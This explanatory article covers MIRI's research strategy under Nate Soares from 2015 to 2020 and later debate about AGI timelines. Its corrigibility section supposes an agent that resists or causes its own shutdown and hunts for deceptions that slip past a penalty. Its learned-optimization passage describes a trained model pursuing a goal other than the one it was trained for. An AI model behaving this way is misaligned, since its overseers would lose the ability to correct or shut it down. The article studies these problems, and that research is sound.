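# MIRI's research strategy under Nate Soares, 2015 to 2020

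## MIRI in 2015 and its agent foundations agenda

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on making smarter-than-human artificial intelligence safe. Its researchers focus mainly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, and on alignment. Alignment is the problem of making a powerful AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. The organisation began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For years its staff mostly wrote about the problem, courted influential thinkers and co-hosted the Singularity Summit conference. In 2013 it changed its name and made technical research its main business, according to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that later became its largest funder.

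Nate Soares became MIRI's executive director on 1 June 2015, replacing Luke Muehlhauser, who was leaving for a research job at the charity evaluator GiveWell. Soares had attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013, while working as an engineer at Google, and joined the staff the following year. Muehlhauser reported in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* that the whole board supported the choice. In *Introductions*, Soares listed growing the research team among his top priorities. MIRI was still small, and spent $1.65 million in 2015.

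### The problems on the agenda

Soares took over a research plan he had helped write. MIRI had released it on 23 December 2014 with six supporting papers. In 2016 MIRI named the plan "Agent Foundations" to distinguish it from a newer one, according to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Agent foundations is mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner should think, decide and trust its successors.

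*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) starts from three challenges: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify goals worth pursuing, and, because early versions will contain mistakes, how to build an agent that helps its programmers correct it. Most of the problems that looked tractable in 2014 concerned reliability.

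One of these was how a reasoner should model a world that contains it. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction describes an ideal predictor that observes an environment from outside, considers every computable environment, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and predicts the next bit of data. A real AI system runs on hardware inside the world it is reasoning about, so it should consider only worlds that contain it. Nobody had a formal account of which worlds those are, or of what "simpler" means among them. Soares and Fallenstein called this problem naturalized induction. They also described a related problem with goals, using the example of a system meant to maximize the amount of diamond in the world. Diamond can be defined precisely in terms of atoms, but the system's model of the world may be a computer program, or quantum physics, with nothing in it labeled "atom".

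Logical uncertainty concerns facts that a reasoner could work out but hasn't. If a box holds a complicated machine that takes in a ball and drops it from one of two chutes, standard probability theory can handle doubt about which machine is in the box. But it assumes that anyone who knows which machine it is also knows where the ball comes out, because it treats reasoners as seeing every logical consequence of what they believe. Real reasoners don't, including AI systems working out the effects of a plan or a piece of software.

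In decision theory, the problem is to define what would happen if a deterministic agent took an action other than the one it will take. Soares and Fallenstein used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When an agent plays against an exact copy of itself, ordinary causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed while varying the agent's own, and so recommends defection. But the copy runs the same program and will make the same move, so the only possible outcomes are joint cooperation and joint defection. A good theory should account for that link, and should also cover harder cases, such as an opponent running the same algorithm in a different programming language, or one that matches the agent only 98% of the time.

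Vingean reflection is named after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict minds smarter than one's own. An AI system that improves itself, or builds a better successor, has to decide whether to trust the result. It can't check what the successor would do in every situation, since if it could, the successor wouldn't be any smarter. It has to argue in general terms, roughly that the successor reasons as it does, and that its own reasoning is sound, so the successor's must be too. This argument fails in formal logic. Gödel showed that a sufficiently powerful consistent system can't prove its own consistency, and an agent that relies on proofs faces the same limit when it tries to verify a successor that uses the same proof system.

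The remaining two topics, error tolerance and value specification, are closer to what most people expect of AI safety. Error tolerance is the problem of building a system that lets its makers correct it. In Soares and Fallenstein's toy version, the task is to find preferences under which an agent shuts down when someone presses a button, but has no incentive to cause or prevent the press. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had a partial solution. Soares and Fallenstein doubted that adding a penalty for deception would work, because an agent would then gain by finding deceptions that fall outside the definition. Value specification is the problem of what to aim the system at. Writing out human intentions in full is hopeless, so the system would have to learn them, and training data can mislead. Given many examples of happy people marked "good", a system might learn the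 simplest rule that fits and build smiling animatronic dolls.

### Why theory had to come first

MIRI used the history of chess to argue for starting with mathematics. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that would lay out the tree of all possible moves and replies, then work backwards from the end. No computer can build the whole tree, but the idea helped programmers understand what their heuristics were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein thought it would be hard to justify confidence in any chess heuristic without that understanding, and they wanted to give general intelligence the same kind of foundation.

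MIRI's researchers also had a reason not to rely on testing. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an evolutionary algorithm meant to produce an oscillator. It turned the tracks on a circuit board into a crude radio that picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have revealed that solution. A smarter search process would find stranger solutions, and the first unexpected one from a superintelligent system could be catastrophic.

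So confidence in such a system would require an exact statement of the problem it is meant to solve and an explanation of why it solves that problem. The explanation has to wait until the system exists, but researchers can start on the statement right away. Soares and Fallenstein doubted that ordinary AI research would produce the statement in time, because causal reasoning might be good enough to build something very powerful even though it leads an agent to defect against its own copy.

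This argument is weaker than the chess story suggests. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that application has often come before theory, so the argument depends on the claim that mistakes in this case would be too damaging to learn from. They also conceded that work on decision theory and logical uncertainty can look like general AI theory and might help people build more capable systems, but they argued that it would help much more with building aligned ones.

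### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known result of the period is about logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Any statement implies every mathematical truth, so if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, "1+1=2" implies that it is. A perfectly consistent reasoner must then be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2, without having calculated anything.

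*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which Soares co-wrote with four others, replaced perfect consistency with a market. Each mathematical sentence is treated as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the reasoner's probability for the sentence, and the reasoner must buy and sell at that price. A slow "deductive process" publishes theorems day by day, and traders look at the price history and place orders. A trader is efficient if the time a computer needs to run its strategy for day n grows only polynomially with n.

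Suppose the market keeps pricing "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at $0.30 for one large n after another, though only a tenth of the digits are 7s. A trader who sells a share receives 30 cents and, one time in ten, pays out a dollar, for an average gain of $0.30 − $0.10 = $0.20 a share. Any unsettled share might turn out to be a 7 and lose the trader 70 cents, so selling a thousand at once would put $700 at risk. But a trader who sells in small lots, waits for the digits to come in, and never risks more than the budget allows will make unlimited gains from a limited stake. If the price stayed below $0.10, buying would work the same way.

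Garrabrant and colleagues defined exploitation roughly as follows. They valued a trader's total holdings on day n under every assignment of true and false that is logically consistent, at the level of "and", "or" and "not", with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if those values, over all days and all such assignments, are bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. Its price for the pi sentences therefore has to approach 0.10, provided the digits really are hard to predict. If some quick formula predicted them, a trader using it could also exploit a price of 0.10, and prices would have to move again.

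The definition also counts gains from bets on sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem, but neither A nor B can be proved alone. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten of B at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. Once the theorem is proved, every remaining assignment makes at least one of the two true, so the shares are worth at least $10 in total.

The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process. The construction combines a growing list of traders into a single "supertrader" and each day sets prices at which the supertrader has nothing to gain. Such prices may not exist if traders can switch abruptly between buying and selling. For example, the sentence "my price in this market is below 50 cents" is true and worth buying at 40 cents, but false and worth selling at 60 cents. If a trader switches from buying to selling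 at exactly 50 cents, the market can't settle at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues avoided this by requiring every strategy to vary continuously with prices, so that a trader who buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between.

A striking number of properties follow from this one condition. Prices converge over time, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. They also reflect patterns in logical facts before those facts are proved. Suppose a very slow program only ever outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. From some day on, a logical inductor gives high probability by day n to the claim that the program's nth output is one of the three, even if running the program would take vastly longer. Logical inductors also treat their later probabilities as more reliable than their present ones while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference,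 which bears directly on Vingean reflection. Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that people had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. Their criterion was designed around two of these and satisfies twelve.

*Logical Induction* acknowledges that its algorithm is extremely inefficient, that it does not choose what to think about, and that many of its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long. It calls the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The paper remains well regarded in its field, and *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it "the crown jewel of the logical uncertainty literature".

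### Other published research to 2020

In July 2016 MIRI announced a parallel agenda on machine learning and planned to spend about half of its research time on it (MIRI, *New paper*, 2016). Taylor (2016) described eight research areas in value specification and error tolerance for systems developed from the machine learning of the day. MIRI's staff later wrote in *2017 in review* (2018) that the work had proved "less obviously tractable" than their other research, and that the people working on it had moved on to other projects.

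In 2017 MIRI released an introduction to functional decision theory, in which an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, given that the same procedure may also be running elsewhere. Such an agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. Scott Garrabrant also reorganised the agenda that year, and in 2018 he and Abram Demski presented the new version as "Embedded Agency", the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about and smaller than it. The new version added one topic, subsystem alignment, which is about how to keep the parts of an AI system from working against each other. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which Garrabrant wrote with Evan Hubinger and three others, applied this concern to machine learning. Training may produce a model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and that goal may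 differ from the one it was trained on.

MIRI (2020) named two pieces of public work from that year as the most interesting. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agency by deriving the boundary between agent and environment from how one divides up a situation, rather than assuming it. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the hypotheses the reasoner can consider. Both go back to the 2014 question of how an agent can model a world that contains it.

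### How much progress was it?

Each year Soares predicted how much progress MIRI would make in each area, and afterwards graded it from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). The grades below come from MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) and *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), with his predictions in brackets. Garrabrant joined him in grading the 2017 progress.

| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
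|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 5 (3) | 5 (5) | 2 (2) |
| Decision theory | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 3 (3) |
| Vingean reflection | 3 (3) | 4 (1) | 4 (1) |
| Error tolerance | 1 (3) | 1 (3) | 2 (1) |
| Value specification | 1 (1) | 2 (3) | 1 (1) |

MIRI gave these ratings to its own work, and each reflects the biggest result in its area, so a single strong theorem can earn a 5. The ratings are still unflattering. MIRI made progress where the questions were already mathematical in form. In 2015 and 2016, Soares three times expected modest progress on how to correct an AI system and what goals to give it, and each time MIRI made less progress than he expected.

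Open Philanthropy carried out the main outside assessment of MIRI's research in 2016, while deciding on a grant. It asked MIRI for its best recent work and got five results, four on logical uncertainty and one on reflective reasoning. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) and eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors, examined the papers. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, except for a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on theorem provers that reason about themselves. According to Open Philanthropy, the advisers thought the results as a whole were what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

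The advisers were more critical of the agenda's relevance. They generally didn't think solving its problems was crucial. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. ("Transformative" was Open Philanthropy's word for AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution.) Within the year, MIRI's senior staff came to think short timelines were more likely.

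Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed with a good deal of this. He didn't expect real AI systems to work by proving theorems either. One adviser had objected that practical systems would be heuristic reasoners, to which these logical puzzles might never apply. Soares answered that a heuristic approximation of something that wouldn't work probably won't work well either. He traced most of the dispute to two other questions, which reviews of individual papers could hardly settle: how hard it is to align a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and how far basic research can change what kind of AI arrives first. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about alignment without theory, and more hopeful that research could change what kind of AI arrives first.

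Before the reviews, Soares put the chance that outside reviewers would call a paper "good" at 20% for "Inductive Coherence" and 8% for "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", both on logical uncertainty. He gave the Fallenstein and Kumar paper 10%, and it did best. MIRI told Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that's right, the poor reviews are weak evidence against the research, but a funder also has few ways to tell good work from bad. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to outside review.

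It considered granting $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers, but granted $500,000. It gave the money despite "strong reservations", partly because it was unsure of its own verdict and partly because MIRI had worked on the problem when few others did.

The one large gap in the review was logical induction, the fifth result. Only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, because MIRI hadn't written it up and had asked for confidentiality. MIRI (2016) replied that "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" had led directly to it. According to Soares's comments, one paper gave a method for respecting logical relations between claims and the other a method for learning statistical patterns. The simple versions of the two methods didn't fit together, and logical induction came out of the attempts to combine them. This is decent evidence that the reviewers undervalued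 the two papers as steps toward later work, though it doesn't address the advisers' doubts about where that work was leading.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy made MIRI another grant, of $3.75 million over three years, by far the largest contribution MIRI had received. Open Philanthropy explained that a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a very positive review of logical induction, and that it had not found anyone of that standing so enthusiastic before. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical of MIRI's research, but it wrote that the case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable" had become much more robust.

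## Shorter timelines and the argument that there is no fire alarm for AGI

In April 2017 MIRI told its supporters that its senior staff had come to think it more likely that AGI would be built soon. On average, the research staff gave moderately more probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier, though they still thought it quite likely that AGI would not have arrived by then. MIRI gave no exact figures and reported no consensus among its researchers.

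MIRI listed four main reasons, three about the effort going into AI research and one about what AI could do. AI research was attracting more money and excitement, so it would probably attract more talented people. DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's FAIR laboratory had made AGI their stated goal, and many researchers seemed more willing to discuss it. Groups associated with AGI also looked more profitable. The last reason was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which within a few months had gone from being unable to beat the weakest human professionals to dominating the best. MIRI's staff were struck that existing, fairly general methods, with enough computing power, had met so few obstacles in a game that people find hard, without what they considered a large conceptual advance. So they lowered their estimate of how many breakthroughs AI still needed to rival humans in other areas.

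MIRI reasoned that if AGI came soon, few important new organisations would have time to enter the field, so the existing ones would have more influence and MIRI's relations with them would matter more. Research would also have to produce useful results sooner, and to apply to AGI that was more likely to resemble the machine learning systems of the day. MIRI had already been moving in both directions and now moved faster. Soares handed staff management to Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, to free time for research. MIRI shifted its outreach towards comparing views with OpenAI, DeepMind, other safety groups and funders. It also began exploring new research directions, which it planned to keep private at least through late 2017.

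The new estimate was awkward for agent foundations because 2035 was only 18 years away. Open Philanthropy's advisers had been most doubtful of the research's value should deep learning succeed that soon.

### Smoke under the door

On 13 October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, published "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". In its December fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) referred readers to this essay and the April update for its "new views". The update had given reasons to think AGI was nearer, while the essay was mostly about how people should act when they can't tell how near it is.

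He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Students filled out a questionnaire in a small room while the experimenters let in smoke through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. If three students together each had the same 75% chance of reporting it, and decided independently, about 98% of groups would have reported it (1 − 0.25³). Only three of the eight groups did, or 38%. When a student sat with two actors told to look unconcerned, 10% of the students reported it.

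Yudkowsky's explanation was that nobody wants to look panicky. Each person acts calm while checking how the others react, and so sees only calm faces. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false, yet people leave when they hear one. He inferred that an alarm works mainly by creating common knowledge. Everyone knows it has gone off, knows that everyone else knows, and so on, so nobody loses face by leaving.

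Katja Grace (2021) of the research group AI Impacts writes that Latané and Darley preferred a slightly different explanation, in which people with relaxed companions fail to see the smoke as a possible danger. A textbook chapter from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, gives a similar explanation. If it is right, the students were mistaken rather than embarrassed, and better evidence might help them as much as social permission would. The chapter also describes a 2011 analysis of more than 105 studies, which found that the presence of others made less difference when the need for help was obvious. Both explanations therefore predict inaction about AGI while the signs stay ambiguous.

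Yudkowsky predicted that people would always be able to dispute whatever evidence appeared, and that no sign short of a running AGI would make it common knowledge that the time had come to act and that acting was socially acceptable. MIRI's newsletter quoted a related prediction that after the next breakthrough, nobody would know how many more breakthroughs AGI needed, and that this would probably remain so "until very near the end".

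One reason is that people explain AI's successes away, often correctly. Nobody knows in advance how hard a task is for a machine, so the first impressive feats tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers learned mainly that narrow methods are enough for chess. AlphaGo's methods were more general, and Yudkowsky took it more seriously, but people could still argue that Go had turned out to be easy.

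Yudkowsky also thought that leading scientists were relying on tests for AGI that would be met too late. They would believe AGI was close when they could see how to build it with current tools, when their own work stopped feeling difficult, or when an AI seemed really smart to them. He treated the last of these as equivalent to AGI already existing, which now looks wrong. One later reader remarked that ChatGPT already seemed pretty smart in conversation, yet few people concluded that it was AGI.

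### Five arguments against waiting

The essay argued against leaving alignment work until AGI is visibly close. Yudkowsky began with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that if astronomers spotted an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. In his view, anyone who seriously proposed to wait would have a schedule of what to do and when to start. He saw no such schedule for AGI and took this as a sign of procrastination.

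One reader objected that the astronomers in this story have seen the ship, while nobody has seen an AGI. That may justify preparing less, but hardly justifies doing nothing. More importantly, the argument doesn't show which early work is useful. Yudkowsky cited MIRI's two research agendas and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by researchers elsewhere, but someone can accept Russell's point and still doubt that any of this work would help.

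Yudkowsky also argued from history that not seeing how to do something feels much the same two years before the breakthrough as it does fifty years before. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky acknowledged that people had also said "decades" and been right.

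These are two memorable failures, and without a count of the forecasts that turned out well, we can't tell from them how often experts are this wrong. But an example from another reader shows that such errors can happen without bad reasoning. Suppose someone rolls a twenty-sided die until it comes up 1. The expected number of remaining rolls is always 20, even after a hundred misses and even just before the roll that succeeds. A forecaster who can't see progress building up will correctly give the same long estimate right to the end, but should also give the next roll a 5% chance of success. For AGI, then, the argument supports preparing for an early arrival but doesn't show that one is likely.

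Yudkowsky added that a breakthrough depends on the best knowledge in a field, while most people use average knowledge to judge how far off it is. Three months before finishing the first nuclear reactor, Fermi already knew that it would work, but physicists outside the project probably still thought it was decades off. If Fermi and the Wrights could be wrong about their own work, outsiders should trust their impressions even less.

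A reader who worked on applications of machine learning offered some evidence against a large hidden lead in AI. If secret research were far ahead of published research, insiders should find most new papers unimpressive compared with what they could already do, and outsiders should often be surprised by how much was possible. This reader found new papers surprisingly weak about as often as surprisingly strong. That is a reasonable check on how far ahead the laboratories were in 2017, though it is one person's impression, and a lead could develop later.

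The argument from better tools concerns researchers who think AGI is far off because their work is so hard. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how long it takes before one computer science graduate can do in a week anything that neural networks could do at the start. The most common answer was five years. Researchers at the frontier will always find their work difficult, because their job is to do what isn't yet easy, so the difficulty is a poor guide to how much is left. Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from the atom as "moonshine" in 1933, when physicists had to split atoms laboriously by bombarding them with particles. The argument is a good reply to people who forecast from their own frustration, but it doesn't do much to address the possibility that AGI needs ideas nobody has had yet, since better tools make known methods easier and may not supply new ones.

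Yudkowsky's last argument was that most people who confidently said AGI was far away weren't relying on any model of progress. At a conference, he had heard a panel of well-known researchers mostly agree that AGI was very distant. He asked them to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, they tentatively gave two answers. One was a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was a score of 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best result at the time was between 50 and 60%, and within a few months a paper reported about 70%. With a year left, the prediction that AI would not reach 80% still held but looked less safe.

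He found the same weakness in a survey of 352 machine learning researchers that Grace and several colleagues published in 2017. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast reached 50% in 44 years. They asked others when all occupations would be fully automatable, which ought to mean nearly the same thing, and that forecast reached 50% in 121 years. Yudkowsky thought the answers differed because people were asked for estimates they couldn't make and knew which answer sounded respectable.

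Commenters who knew the survey attributed the 77-year gap to the order of the questions. The people asked about occupations first gave dates for four particular jobs, then for a job they chose themselves as one machines would take over especially late, and finally for "all occupations". Anyone trying to be consistent would give a later date at each step. The gap is therefore poor evidence of social pressure, but it is still evidence that the respondents had no settled view, since a few earlier questions could change their answer so much.

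Some people who expected a long wait did have reasons. The reader who worked on machine learning applications thought that performance was rising mainly because researchers used more computing power, that systems were very poor at applying what they learned from one problem to another, and that AGI would need new theory. The reader also admitted giving inconsistent numbers when people asked for dates. Such reasons can justify doubt about a short timeline without supporting any particular long one. Yudkowsky's criticism also applies to short timelines, because nobody can be confident that AGI is close without a model of progress.

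He proposed a test for people who felt too uncertain to act. They should imagine that they believed AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, and that everyone else believed this too and agreed on the right response. If acting then felt much easier, their hesitation had little to do with the date. He suggested that people who sincerely meant to work on alignment later spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best plan they could, and publish it even if it was bad.

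### Do people need an alarm?

Grace agreed with about half of the essay, but not with its account of how people respond to danger. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with unconcerned actors stayed where they were even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, then readily obeyed a person in a vest. Grace also collected tweets about people ignoring alarms, which are weaker evidence because some may describe drills. But the films show that an alarm doesn't reliably stop people in a group from feeling too embarrassed to act.

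Grace suspects that fire alarms, when they work, mostly alert people who haven't noticed the fire, for example because they are asleep. They may also bring in an authority that orders everyone out, make an unbearable noise, or give a worried person something to cite besides a hunch. Most of these effects come in degrees, and some already existed for AI. Someone who feared AI in 2021 could cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

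Grace then looked at how societies had reacted to other risks. Concern about recombinant DNA began with a few scientists worried about some experiments, and it grew despite opposition from colleagues until it led to the Asilomar conference. A 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences seems to have prompted several countries to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but smaller groups had already been worried enough to investigate. Grace found no moment in either case when everyone suddenly agreed. People responded to growing evidence, and those who spoke up early made it easier for others to do the same.

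This undercuts the choice Yudkowsky offered between acting now and waiting for a signal that will never come, because people can also act a little more as the evidence grows. Grace accepted that fear of looking foolish makes people too slow to act and recommended correcting for that bias, but did not consider the lack of an alarm a reason to leap into action.

A reader replied that Grace had shown only that natural alarms are rare, and that Yudkowsky would gladly accept this. The reader argued that common knowledge takes effort to create, and that societies respond badly if nobody builds a mechanism for it. The reader's main example was COVID-19, where the international response failed to prevent a disaster. Grace had cited the same pandemic as a case where people took plenty of precautions without any alarm. Gradual concern led to action against COVID-19, but much of it came late, and the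 same process will suffice for AGI only if the danger grows slowly enough. Grace was open to building alarms, and noted that people can more easily write cautious rules in advance, when doing so doesn't make them look frightened.

### The prediction in late 2026

Yudkowsky expected heads of major AI groups to still be writing articles against worrying about AGI when only the last piece of it was missing. He thought people wouldn't feel free to suggest that AGI was even 10 or 15 years away until the signs were blatant.

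By late 2026, senior figures in AI and some governments were speaking openly of AGI as near. Paul Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy in 2016 and had recently joined OpenAI's board, said in an interview that there was a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) collects news reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model because of concerns about safety and self-improvement, and that OpenAI joined its call for slower development without giving details. This is the clearest challenge to Yudkowsky's essay, because leaders of the field are among those raising the alarm, and they are talking about much shorter periods than he thought would be acceptable to mention.

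Forecasters still disagree about timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, AI will be able to replace a team of the world's best AI researchers. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. These forecasts are for different milestones, so comparing the dates overstates the disagreement. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives more than 50%.

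The recent forecasts also support Yudkowsky's doubts about prediction. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The larger change in November came mainly from a report by the evaluation group METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's own contribution had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%. So developments inside a leading laboratory surprised a group that specialises in these forecasts, much as the argument about peak knowledge would suggest.

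On the other hand, these forecasters had a model precise enough to turn out wrong, and they acknowledged the error and revised the model. Yudkowsky had complained in 2017 that people had no models at all. His panel's caution about robots has also held up fairly well, since nine years later Erdil was predicting that AI could control robots folding laundry at roughly human speed by 2027.

Some of the old social pressure remains. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that superintelligence would arrive by 2030, one reader asked whether he had "a real job" that involved using AI every day. The reader had such a job and saw no sign of what Patel described. Patel (2026) answers the question in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. Yudkowsky had predicted that people would judge the distance to AGI from their own daily work. Williams (2026) defended taking near-term superintelligence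 seriously, but still called the people who expect it crazy in the title, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*.

Yudkowsky wrote that the signs might become blatant very soon before the end, and that people would go on disagreeing even then. How accurate the essay proves therefore depends on when AGI arrives. If it arrives in 2027, the open alarm of 2026 will have come late and amid disagreement, as he said it might. If it arrives in 2040, people will have been discussing it openly for well over a decade, and his prediction that they would remain as uncertain as they were in 2017 until very near the end will have been wrong.

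The exchange between Erdil and Kokotajlo is harder to reconcile with the essay's argument. Patel had expected a debate, but the two agreed that society needs a workable plan for how AI might transform the world, whichever of their estimates is right. Yudkowsky had feared that people would keep treating uncertainty about the date as a reason to put off such plans.

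## Deconfusion and the research programme of 2017 to 2020

MIRI had set out a plan of its own in December 2017. It worked backward from the outcome it wanted, asking at each step what would most likely have come just before. In the long run, MIRI argued, humanity should work out what a good future looks like. Nobody could say much about that yet, and rushing to lock in one vision would probably lead to catastrophic mistakes, so people would need a stable period in which to think. They couldn't have one while AGI threatened to cause a catastrophe within a few decades. Someone would therefore have to end that danger first, probably with some new technology. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before anything else that could end the danger, so the developers of an early AGI would have to use it to produce that technology.

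The AGI in this plan would be limited to a small set of science and engineering tasks and have no more ability than they require, because MIRI expected each extra capability to make alignment harder. Its developers would need tight security, a commitment to the common good and a long enough lead over competitors to spend substantial time on safety. They would also need to know what problem each part of the system was working on, and why the parts were safe in combination. MIRI compared this to secure software, where a security professional can explain simply why a program has no unforeseen vulnerabilities. The developers would change the system only in ways that left them able to give such an explanation.

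MIRI didn't think developers could add this kind of understanding to most AGI designs afterwards, at least not without several years' delay. So the first step had to be steering leading researchers toward designs that people could understand and align, and MIRI intended its own research to help with this.

The plan describes what MIRI thought success would look like, but does not predict success. MIRI knew of no AGI project that met the plan's conditions. It thought other routes to a good outcome were less likely but still worth some of the world's effort.

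### Deconfusion

Before MIRI could recommend a design, it had to know what makes a design alignable, and its researchers didn't think anyone had the concepts needed to answer that question. Soares called the work of finding such concepts deconfusion. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, which other MIRI staff helped to write, Soares (2018) described it as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

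Soares's first example was infinity. As a ten-year-old he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. He thought the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. In the late nineteenth century Georg Cantor supplied the missing concept, that two collections have the same size if their members can be paired off. Adding eight items to the front of an endless list doesn't change its size, because the new list still pairs off with the old one, first with first and second with second. But subtracting infinity from both sides isn't legitimate, because infinity minus infinity has no single answer. Removing all the counting numbers from the counting numbers leaves nothing, while removing only those above 8, which are also infinitely many, leaves eight.

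By the age of twenty Soares, though he was no Cantor, no longer made the mistake, because he had learned the concepts that Cantor and others had worked out. His second example was Michael Faraday, who discovered many electromagnetic phenomena by following an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and expressed its content in a few equations, after which the field grew quickly. Soares said that MIRI's research at the time was "at best" comparable to Faraday's journal.

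Soares was still confused about what "optimization" and "aiming" mean. Deep Blue and AlphaGo reason about a game board, and nobody needs to fear that they would take over the world, even if they ran on an implausibly powerful computer. Some alignment problems seem to arise only once a system reasons about the real world, but Soares couldn't say exactly what that means. It can't require a correct theory of physics, because ancient hunter-gatherers reasoned well about forests they believed to be full of spirits. Perhaps the system has to contain a small model of all of reality, but that doesn't explain why a forest full of spirits would count as such a model and a chessboard wouldn't.

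This worried Soares because people can build AGI without answering such questions. Evolution produced human intelligence through blind search. It selected for genes that spread, yet the people who resulted enjoy ice cream and use birth control. Developers who reach AGI through a similar search might also get a system that pursues something other than what they selected for.

Deconfusion differs from making current systems more robust, for example less likely to fail on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers can measure robustness, and can often improve the score without learning why the system behaves as it does, but they have no such score for deconfusion. Soares valued logical induction because it made MIRI less confused about how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims, and he didn't expect machine learning researchers to use it. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, said that without the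 concept of deconfusion, MIRI's efforts would seem "mostly inane".

That makes it hard to tell whether the research is working. Soares acknowledged that for the time being people had to judge it mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. His historical examples give little guidance on how to judge it, because anyone with a wire and a magnet could check Faraday's discoveries long before Maxwell wrote his equations, and other mathematicians could check Cantor's proofs.

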